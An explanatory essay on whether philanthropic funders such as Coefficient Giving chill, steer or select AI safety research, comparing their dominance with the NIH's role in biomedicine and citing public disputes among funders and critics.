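# Funder influence on AI safety research compared with government and industry research funding

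## What does it mean for a funder to chill research?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by pursuing goals that nobody gave them or through misuse by people. Much of the work outside companies and governments depends on a few philanthropic funders, and critics say that researchers are afraid to disagree with those funders. Others reply that this pressure is milder than the pressure from a government agency, which can cancel grants when the politics change, or from a company, which can block a paper's publication. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the critics describe pressure that exists now, while the others compare it with the conditions attached to the money a researcher would have had instead.

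AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical research in 2025 and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The larger technical employers included the UK government's AI Security Institute (50 people), the AI companies Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30), and METR (31), a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Most university groups had fifteen people or fewer, and a few researchers were listed on their own. The figures are rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and readers objected that the company numbers looked low. Where researchers work matters because it affects who funds them. A professor usually draws a salary from the university and seeks grants for students and equipment. An independent researcher may live on a single grant,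 and a company's safety staff have one employer, which also owns the product they study.

Researchers seeking grants for AI safety have few funders to choose from. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the field's open problems, lists four. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The others are the Cooperative AI Foundation, the AI Security Institute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Moskovitz.

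### Four effects of funding

The word "chill" comes from American free-speech law. Youn (2013) defines a chilling effect as one that occurs when a government action indirectly deters a speaker from exercising First Amendment rights. Chen (2026), reviewing the legal scholar Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects*, traces the term's prominence to the 1950s and 1960s, when the Supreme Court struck down overreaching laws from the McCarthy era. The First Amendment restricts governments, so it does not stop a private foundation from dropping a critic. But the term also has a wider sense that covers foundations, in which people hold back lawful, honest work or speech because they fear a penalty, whether or not anyone threatened one. Calvert (2025) includes job loss and social ostracism among these penalties, alongside legal sanctions.

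A chilled researcher censors herself by dropping a topic, changing her wording or staying silent. For example, she might conclude that a popular test for deceptive AI models is worthless, but write about something else because her funder paid for the test and her grant runs out in the spring.

Agenda steering happens when a funder's choice of what to pay for changes which questions people study. It can happen without researchers fearing the funder or anyone altering a result. Suppose a foundation offers grants for work on deception in chatbots and none for work on how chatbots affect children. Ten labs might study deception and report honestly, but their work wouldn't answer the question about children. Funders' preferences matter most for expensive research, because researchers can often do cheap work without a grant. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews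 with experts, a computational paper can cost under a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Companies can steer more narrowly. *The Science for Profit Model* describes corporations paying for research that may be sound but whose focus guarantees an answer that won't hurt the company.

Suppression means blocking, delaying or altering an existing finding. For example, a company's safety team might discover that a model helps users get past a bank's fraud checks, and the legal department might hold the paper until the company retires the model. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, distinguish "hard" censorship, in which an authority uses its power to stop an idea from spreading, from "soft" censorship, which works through social punishment or the threat of it, including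 double standards in funding. Hard censorship is close to suppression as defined here, and soft censorship is one cause of self-censorship.

Selection happens when a funder picks people who already agree with it. A donor who expects AI to surpass humans within five years might fund ten applicants who expect the same. All ten then publish exactly what they think, which matches the donor's view. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls the commercial version "industrial selection". A company funds those scientists in a diverse pool whose views and methods suit it, and otherwise leaves them alone. Because grants lead to papers and papers to promotion, the favoured views become more common in the field even though no individual has changed her mind.

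The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Banning funders from vetoing papers would prevent some suppression, but it would do nothing for a field whose main funder had backed only like-minded people. Some steering is unavoidable, since any funder with a limited budget has to choose among questions, but it becomes a worry mainly where no other funder chooses differently.

### The funder's levers

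Funders influence research most visibly through their choice of topics, often in public. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, issued in 2025, set out the kinds of work the funder hoped to support. Funders can also influence topics by accident. Open Philanthropy's *Managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly* reports that when staff told a grantee (a person or organisation that receives a research grant) that an activity sounded good, the grantee would occasionally come back with a major proposal to do it, even when the grantee had good reasons to think it a bad idea. Open Philanthropy responded by encouraging staff to label such remarks as off the cuff and requiring grant investigators to get approval before expressing "strong interest" to an applicant.

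Contract terms set what the money may be spent on and when it arrives. A funder that pays in stages can stop paying partway through, while one that makes an unconditional gift has little to enforce. Terms can also require secrecy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that scientists inside technology companies generally have to sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and get approval before they publish.

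That approval is a form of pre-publication review, the right of a funder or employer to see, delay or change a paper before it appears. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that when a company reviews papers before release, work that shows a product's benefits will reach a journal more easily than work that shows its harms, so the published record becomes biased even if every paper in it is accurate.

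Grantees' need for renewal gives a funder power over them even if it never refuses anyone. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, writes that one programme officer's decision can virtually dictate whether a grantee survives, and recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars, who advises wealthy donors and runs a small fund, acknowledges a conflict of interest in arguing for more grantmakers. Still, his anecdote shows how this power works, since the organisations considered the funder's opinion in meetings it did not attend.

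Finally, a funder can influence research through what it tells other funders. Coefficient Giving advises outside donors as well as Good Ventures, so its opinion of a project can affect funding it does not control. Its refusal to fund a project may also discourage other donors, even when the project simply did not fit its plans that year.

### What speaking out could cost

A simple formula puts the levers on one scale:

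expected loss from speaking = p × s × (1 − r)

Here p is the added chance that the funder withdraws because the researcher spoke, s is the funder's share of her income, and r is the share of the lost money that other funders would replace. If her grant had a 20% chance of ending anyway and her criticism raises that to 25%, p is 5%.

Suppose a researcher believes p is 5%, gets 80% of her income from one funder, and expects other sources to replace a quarter of that money if she loses it. Her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.03, or 3% of her income. These numbers are illustrative.

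Dependence on one funder does not by itself show that research is chilled. A company employee gets all of her salary from one source, but if she could replace three quarters of it by moving to a rival firm, p would have to reach 12% before her expected loss matched the grantee's. The grantee is vulnerable because r, the share of lost funding she could replace, is low. Lewars proposes that the true test of over-concentration is whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left, and he thinks the answer is often no. This is a near-monopsony, a market in which one buyer, here one funder, pays for most of the work. If r is zero, the grantee's expected loss rises to 4%. r may also fall when she speaks, if the funder's poor opinion of her reaches the donors who would have replaced it.

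The 3% average loss also combines two very different outcomes. In 95 cases out of 100 the researcher in the example loses nothing, and in the other five she loses 60% of her income, which would force a small nonprofit with a few months' savings to close. Because most of the benefit of a good criticism goes to the rest of the field, she gains little by speaking up, and an average loss of 3% may be enough to keep her quiet.

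The researcher's decision depends on their belief about p, which can be far from the truth. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) found self-censorship among US health researchers after a political attack on their grants, although the funding agency had defended every grant and withdrawn none. Researchers can therefore be afraid even when their funder is tolerant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted critics to feel rewarded, which amounts to wanting p below zero. One reader of its post suggested a prize for the grantees who had most changed its mind about something important. Open Philanthropy replied that such rewards could take a fair amount of work to get right, and that it often wanted smaller feedback about its processes.

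A deeper objection to the formula is that it treats silence as the outcome of a calculation. In Chen's account, Penney argues that this fits poorly with research on human behaviour, because people act on limited information and rarely weigh consequences consistently. Penney instead emphasises observation, uncertainty, personalisation and power, with personal threats chilling most. A grantee of a dominant foundation can face all four. She reports to the funder, she may know her programme officer by name, and she may not know where she stands, since Open Philanthropy says it often withholds its level of interest to avoid raising false hopes. The formula is best read as a measure of what someone has at stake, which helps in comparing funding systems but is a poor predictor of who will speak.

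### Why chilling is hard to measure

Chilling is hard to detect because no database lists the papers that people decided against writing. A funder that hears few complaints also cannot easily tell whether researchers are content or afraid. Open Philanthropy recognized this problem in its own work, where it got little pushback by default and worried that it was making mistakes nobody wanted to mention.

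American judges have struggled with the same problem for decades. The law review article *Chill* contrasts two Supreme Court cases. In *Laird v. Tatum*, the court turned away people who said that army surveillance had chilled their speech, holding that a merely "subjective" chill was no substitute for specific harm. In *Meese v. Keene*, it heard a film exhibitor who feared for his reputation if he showed films that the government had labelled "political propaganda". The court has never set out a test for how much proof a claim of chilled speech needs.

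Surveys can undercount chilling, because the researchers most afraid of a funder have the most reason not to answer. In a field of about a thousand people, anonymity gives limited protection, because a specific complaint about a specific grant can identify whoever made it. Surveys also tend to miss people who have already left. They can overcount chilling too, because, as Clark and colleagues point out, peer review (the judgment of a paper or proposal by other specialists) is ambiguous enough that an author of weak work may sincerely believe it was censored. Clark and colleagues also cite a study in which ethics boards rejected proposals to test for discrimination against white men more often than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently, which only a comparison of their decisions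 could reveal.

When a funder's grantees all agree with it, outsiders can't tell from the agreement alone whether the grantees are afraid to disagree or were chosen for their views. The best clue is timing. If they published those views before their first grant, selection is the more likely explanation. If their writing shifted afterwards, either fear or honest persuasion could explain it.

### Which evidence shows which effect

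Surveys and interviews remain the main source of evidence on self-censorship, because only the researchers who censor themselves know what they left out. These methods work poorly for detecting agenda steering. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that researchers may not notice outside influences on what they study, so their impressions cannot settle whether an agenda has shifted.

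Counting topics works better for detecting steering, provided the sponsor's interest is clear. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects funded by the food industry, 40% of which looked at physical inactivity and 10% at highly processed food. In AI safety, the same method gives a less clear answer. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations, the field's most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links the change to the spread of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Funders may have pushed in the same direction, and paper counts cannot separate the two causes.

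A contract that lets a funder veto publication shows that the funder could suppress research, but not that it did. Even without such a clause, researchers may fear that their funding won't be renewed. Internal files can show that a funder did suppress research. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* credits the release of millions of pages of company documents with letting outsiders examine how tobacco companies shaped results. Such files usually surface through lawsuits or whistleblowers, so if a private foundation has faced neither, their absence is only weak evidence that it is innocent, and no evidence that it is guilty.

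Comparing results can reveal sponsorship bias, the tendency of studies to favour their funders' interests. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* cites a review of studies on sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes, in which most industry-sponsored studies reported no effect and nearly all independent ones found a link. Such a gap is strong evidence that funding affects results, but it does not show how. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* names suppression of unfavourable studies and convenient research design as likely mechanisms, and selection of sympathetic scientists could produce the same pattern. The method also requires a result that plainly suits the sponsor, which a drinks company has but a foundation that sells nothing lacks. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent would be to test whether grantees' conclusions, on questions such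 as how likely an AI catastrophe is, are closer to the funder's published views than those of researchers it never funded.

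## Is AI safety more dependent on one funder than biomedicine is on the NIH?

A researcher who angers a funder risks more when that funder controls most of the money in her field. AI safety and American academic biomedicine look similar in this respect. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. The US Department of Health and Human Services, mostly through its National Institutes of Health (NIH), supplies about two thirds of the outside money that universities spend on biomedical research. The two funders differ more in how many people within them can approve a grant and in where else a rejected applicant can apply.

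### Who pays for AI safety

The most detailed current list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (updated 1 November 2026). Manifund includes itself because it runs a website where researchers post proposals and donors fund them. Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
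|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
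| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

These figures total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from the major AI companies. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds academic research. Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, lets several donors share one panel of evaluators. The smaller funds mostly back individuals and new projects.

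Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 depends on what counts as AI safety. Manifund's $409 million combines $324 million from a fund devoted to AI with $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Without the second fund, the share falls to 67%. But the public database leaves out some grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which makes the share 69%.

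The 2026 numbers are forecasts, and some are only targets. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics. But Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety alone and counts its biosecurity grants separately. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient Giving, likewise expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures, not counting other donors. The $1 billion forecast may therefore be about right, or a little low.

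Much of the drop to 54% comes from including the OpenAI Foundation, without which Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the foundation is an estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants or a way to apply for one. The table also counts some money twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. It leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and including them would lower Coefficient Giving's share.

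### Different funds, some of the same donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) looks like the natural alternative to Coefficient Giving, and its 2025 money came from a separate source. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Jaan Tallinn as the round's only funder. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The round recommended $34.33 million in funding.

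The 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million, of which Manifund attributes $34.10 million to Tallinn and $29.03 million to Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is also Coefficient Giving's main backer. Tallinn's contribution barely changed, so Moskovitz's money accounts for the whole increase. Moskovitz also helped pay for the first Lightcone Commons round. Counting these sums as Coefficient Giving's raises its share by only about two percentage points. But Moskovitz now supplies 46% of the largest fund open to general applications, which matters to a grantee who has fallen out with him personally. A grantee who has fallen out only with Coefficient Giving's staff is better off, since SFF uses different evaluators.

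Coefficient Giving also directs money from other donors. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported directing more than $1 billion across all causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. By October 2025, the organisation had advised over 20 individual donors on AI safety, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). More donors may follow, since the stock market listings planned by OpenAI and Anthropic would make many of their staff rich. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for their giving. If he is right, the field could gain hundreds of donors while about the same number of people decide which projects get funded.

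### What the NIH pays for

The NIH has a budget of $47.2 billion for fiscal year 2026 and awards about 80% of it to outside institutions, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026* (2026). The NIH's own laboratories receive about 11%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

The NIH's share of academic research funding has to be worked out from a survey of universities by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency. According to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026), universities spent $59.3 billion on biological, biomedical and health sciences in the 2024 fiscal year. NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* shows that the health department, which includes the NIH, paid $30.0 billion of that. Its share was therefore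 51%. Universities themselves paid $13.9 billion. Excluding their money, to compare only funders that a researcher can apply to, raises the department's share to 66%.

The other outside sources are far smaller. Businesses paid $4.0 billion, nonprofits $3.8 billion and the Department of Defense $1.8 billion. The health department also includes agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so the NIH's share is somewhat below 66%. The survey excludes drug companies' in-house research, just as Manifund's table excludes the AI companies' safety teams.

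The universities' own $13.9 billion gives biomedical researchers some protection that AI safety nonprofits lack. A tenured professor who loses a grant usually keeps her job, while a nonprofit that loses its main grant may have to lay off staff. This protection is limited because part of the money covers costs that outside grants leave unpaid, and many medical school researchers raise a large part of their salaries from grants.

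### One funder or two dozen?

The NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, about two dozen of which make grants. Congress sets most of their budgets separately. The largest, the National Cancer Institute, has about $7 billion, or roughly 15% of the NIH total. If the institutes really acted independently, the largest single funder of academic biomedical research would provide about a tenth of the field's funding, whereas Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the funding for AI safety research.

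The NIH also separates reviewing applications from deciding which to fund. A panel of outside scientists scores each proposal, an advisory council gives a second opinion, and the institute's director decides. Programme staff advise applicants and manage grants but do not score applications. A scientist who thinks a panel misjudged a proposal can revise and resubmit it, ask for a different panel, or apply to another institute whose remit covers the work. Public rules on grants add legal safeguards.

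However, the institutes are not fully separate, since they all answer to one NIH director and one president. In March 2025, the NIH announced that a single office, which already ran most of the scientific review panels, would take over the rest. A researcher's topic also narrows her choice of institutes. For someone who studies ageing, one institute may fund nearly everything in her specialty.

Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff on AI safety, more than half of the roughly 140 across all the listed funders. They work in several teams, one of which plans for very powerful AI arriving within a few years, while others allow for longer timelines. Coefficient Giving said in September that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This gives individuals a lot of power, but it can help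 unusual projects because a researcher has to convince one or two people rather than a whole panel. The funder approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first discussing it with the founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman.

Coefficient Giving wrote that its staff sometimes find outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as some conservative policy groups. Applying to a different Coefficient Giving team would not help these applicants unless that team could offer the project to another donor.

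### How the NIH steers without threats

Biomedicine's main alternative to the NIH is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation that pays selected scientists for years at a time and lets them change projects. NIH grants usually fund a specific project, and scientists must show results within a few years to renew them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this difference to test whether the terms of funding change the science. They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 NIH-funded researchers who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the NIH group so that its earlier record matched the HHMI group's.

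After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1% of their field. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own weakest earlier work. Their topics changed in ways that suggested they were trying new lines of research. On this evidence, the NIH's terms made good scientists more cautious, even though nobody at the agency had threatened them.

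The study weighted scientists by their past record, but this cannot fully rule out that HHMI spotted scientists who were about to do their best work. HHMI also provides generous funding, so extra money may explain part of the gain, though money alone does not easily explain why the HHMI scientists also failed more often.

Nicholson and Ioannidis (2012), in *Conform and be funded*, argued that the NIH's review panels favour safe ideas. Among eligible US-based authors with a life science paper that had received at least 1,000 citations since 2001, they found that three out of five did not lead an NIH grant at the time. Panel members' own grants tended to resemble other funded grants. This evidence is weaker than the HHMI comparison, since some of the highly cited authors may not have applied, or may have worked on a colleague's grant.

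There is also evidence that the panels recognise good work. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better review scores produced more papers and citations, even after allowing for the applicant's record. But they could only study funded proposals. A panel might rank conventional projects accurately and still reject unconventional ones, and the study would not detect this.

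Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to move scientists to a different topic. The NIH sometimes sets funds aside for a chosen subject, and Myers compared those subjects with the past work of scientists who did and didn't apply. It took substantial expected funding to move a scientist even slightly away from her usual subject. A funder therefore can't redirect a mature field cheaply, but it can decide which specialists keep getting funded, and new researchers will train in the subjects that offer jobs. Because moving is hard, researchers also depend more on their funder. A scientist whose funder loses interest in her specialty can't easily take up another.

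A funder may be able to steer AI safety research more easily than biomedical research, because AI safety is younger and many people in it are still choosing a subject. Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that a smaller fund had paid for some in the meantime. Its technical grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's letter. Its slowness would have mattered less in a field with five funders of similar size.

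### Did the amyloid hypothesis crowd out its rivals?

The best-known complaint about NIH steering concerns Alzheimer's disease. In 1992, John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid hypothesis, which is that the disease begins when protein fragments called beta-amyloid build up in the brain. Critics argue that this idea attracted so much funding and prestige that other explanations never got a fair test.

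Begley (2019), a reporter for the health news site STAT, drew on more than two dozen interviews. Scientists with other ideas about Alzheimer's described rejected papers, failed grant applications and damaged careers. They blamed believers in the amyloid hypothesis, who had influence over journals, grants and appointments. One researcher was advised to at least pretend that her proposal was related to amyloid, which would be mild self-censorship. Piller (2022) reported in *Science* that the NIH was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mentioned amyloid, or about half of its Alzheimer's funding. That figure is hard to interpret, because a project might well mention amyloid while testing a rival theory, or because the applicant had followed the advice in Begley's article.

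Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis reply that it attracted money because the evidence was good. People with rare mutations that increase the build-up of amyloid develop Alzheimer's early, and drug companies spent billions of their own money on the idea. After many failed trials, lecanemab, a drug that removes amyloid, slowed the disease. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, those who took it declined 27% less over 18 months than those on a placebo. Critics answer that the difference was only 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which patients may not notice. The result makes it unlikely that the hypothesis was entirely wrong, but it doesn't show that the other theories deserved so little funding.

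Most of the evidence for crowding out is testimony from people whose applications failed, and they have reason to blame the judges. Nobody knows what a more varied programme would have found. But crowding out is plausible even without a domineering agency. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that when eminent life scientists died early, researchers who had never worked with them began publishing more in their fields, and those papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to hold back while a leading figure is alive. If the NIH relies on a field's leading figures to review proposals, their opinions can limit what it funds, and applying to a different panel won't help a dissenter much if the same specialists advise both.

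### The Gates Foundation and malaria

Malaria research is a closer parallel to AI safety, because a private foundation became its dominant funder within a few years. The Gates Foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria since 2000 when Arata Kochi, the head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, sent his director-general a memo that McNeil (2008) reported in *The New York Times*. Kochi warned that the foundation's dominance could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. He wrote that many leading malaria researchers now belonged to a "cartel" whose members depended on linked funding and had an interest in protecting each other's work, which made it harder for the WHO to get independent reviews. He also objected that the foundation answered to nobody but itself.

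Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, disagreed. He said the foundation did not hold the scientists it supported captive and encouraged outside review.

Part of the dispute was about whether to give infants malaria drugs at set intervals, even if they were not infected. Kochi thought foundation-backed scientists were pressing the WHO to recommend the treatment before the evidence justified it. The WHO did recommend it in 2010 for parts of Africa, so the scientists had a reasonable case. Kochi was also defending his own organisation's authority, and he named no researcher who had kept quiet for fear of losing a grant. His memo is better evidence that there were too few independent reviewers than that researchers were afraid to speak.

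AI safety is such a small field that it would be hard to find experts who had never taken money from the main funders, and NIH panels, too, consist largely of scientists with NIH grants. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) created a panel of nine outside organisations to advise on disputed grants, though the panel cannot approve or block them. Manifund lists the four members whose names are public. Three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received funding recommendations ranging from about $290,000 to $920,000 in SFF's 2025 round.

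### Where a rejected applicant can go

Biomedical researchers have more places to apply than AI safety researchers, but each is competitive. Outside funders other than the health department paid for about $15 billion of biomedical research at universities in 2024. At the NIH, only 17% of applicants received funding in 2025, according to AAMC's *How NIH investment fuels American economy* (2026). The agency paid several years of some grants in advance, which left money for nearly 5,600 fewer awards than in 2024. An applicant can try another institute, but with about a one-in-six chance each time, she may go a long time without a grant.

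AI safety funders other than Coefficient Giving expect to give about $850 million in 2026, but most of them choose grantees themselves. Those that take general applications expect to give only $142 million in total, and three quarters of that comes from SFF and Lightcone Commons, which both receive money from Moskovitz.

These funds may be enough for a researcher who needs $100,000, since several of them specialise in small grants. A large organisation would have a much harder time. Kairos, which trains and recruits people for AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, while the largest recommendation in Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was about $2 million. Kairos would do badly on Lewars's test of over-concentration, since only a few other funders are big enough to replace Coefficient Giving, and none of those takes general applications. One reason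 good organisations still lack money, Muehlhauser wrote, is that some are trying to diversify and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer.

Having several funders also may not make a group much less dependent on its largest one, since some may give only a small share. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, named five principal supporters when it announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. One of them, SFF, recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in its 2025 round, about 3% of the total.

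Some grantees protect themselves by limiting how much they take from any one source. Coefficient Giving reported that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single funder such as Good Ventures, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to help them. By the formula for the cost of speaking out, if the researcher in the earlier example got 40% of her income from her main funder instead of 80%, her expected loss would fall from 3% to 1.5%. But under such a limit she can accept Coefficient Giving's money only as fast as she finds other donors, and because those donors are scarce, her growth is limited too.

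AI safety organisations are more dependent on Coefficient Giving than university biomedical researchers are on the NIH, even though the two funders' market shares are similar. A scientist who has offended one NIH official can turn to another of its institutes or panels, and her university usually keeps paying her. An AI safety nonprofit has neither protection, and the larger it grows, the fewer funders could replace its main one. The NIH's separate institutes protect a scientist less if most of her field rejects her theory, because the same specialists may advise all of them. She might do better with a funder where support from one grantmaker is enough, if she can find that support.

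## What is the evidence that philanthropic funders chill AI safety researchers?

The evidence that philanthropic funders chill AI safety researchers comes mostly from a few public disputes since 2021. Good Ventures has confirmed that it won't fund some topics, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has withdrawn a grant because of what a researcher said in public. Most reports that researchers stay silent out of fear are second-hand.

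### Warnings to critics

In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the academic study of threats to human survival, including AI. They argued that the field relied on a narrow set of moral and technological assumptions and needed a wider range of people to judge the risks. In an online post about the paper, they wrote that reviewers had warned them they could lose funding because of it, but that they did not know whether this fear was justified.

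Commenters answered that the institute where one of them worked had kept receiving grants. This makes it unlikely that funders punished the whole institute, but it is little evidence of how they would treat one of its researchers who applied on her own. One unpunished critic is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. It would take 59 critics in a row keeping their funding to rule out, with 95% confidence, the 5% risk per critic used in the earlier example.

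The reviewers' warnings are better evidence of what people in the field believed. Some reviewers thought the risk was real enough to mention to Cremer and Kemp, who published anyway.

Oliver Habryka has made the most detailed case that criticising funders can hurt the chances of getting a grant. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety happens. In an online exchange in late 2024, he said his best guess was that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could strongly affect whether Open Philanthropy could get a grant approved. He thought that criticising Open Philanthropy itself mattered much less. He named no grantee who had lost money this way.

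He was replying to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had written in *lukeprog's quick takes* that it was normal for grantees to disagree with his team, even on major questions. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such risks at all. He said its grantees often disagreed with each other too, and some argued for nearly opposite policies.

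Muehlhauser's figure is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not require its grantees to share its views. It is weaker evidence about the risk to critics, because it covers only grantees and leaves out anyone the funder may have turned down for their views. A researcher may also find it much easier to say that the funder overestimates the danger of AI than to tell its main donor that he is doing harm. Habryka's claim is about criticism of the donor, while Muehlhauser's examples are mostly about disagreements over AI.

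Rejected applicants can rarely find out whether criticizing the funder was the cause. Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it turned down most opportunities, for a wide variety of reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about why it rejected particular ones were wrong. But applicants who don't learn the real reason can't rule out retaliation, and a funder that did punish critics could do so without anyone noticing.

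Habryka's own case is mixed evidence. Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding all of Lightcone's programmes except LessWrong when he wrote in 2024 that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". Two years later, Moskovitz gave money through Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform run by Habryka, one of his most outspoken critics. According to Manifund, the launch plan was for Moskovitz to contribute about $5 million to the first round, and $10 million over the first year if it went well. Most of this goes to other projects, but Lightcone Commons charges a 3% fee on top.

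### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The clearest evidence of pressure on topics comes from Good Ventures. In 2024, Alexander Berger announced that the foundation would leave a handful of smaller areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not expand into new causes in the near term. The only area he named was research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to explore. Forum readers added that the foundation was also leaving wild animal welfare and work on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

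Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and wrote that staff would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. An applicant whose topic was still eligible could therefore have a lower chance of funding than before if her project seemed likely to need explaining to the donors.

Habryka argued on a 2025 podcast that this second restriction was the important one. In his account, Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, a project had to be obviously low-risk for the donors' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, staff would have avoided borderline projects as well as prohibited ones. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode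 but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

Moskovitz had already objected to this account of his motives in the 2024 discussion. He wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because unusual grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, all of which he had less of than money. As an example, he cited his 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed him. He had once suggested giving an independent fund its own endowment so that its choices would not reflect on him, but his team told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway.

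He also said he did not want to find out that he had paid for an event that gave a platform to somebody he loathed, a reason that had little to do with other people's opinions.

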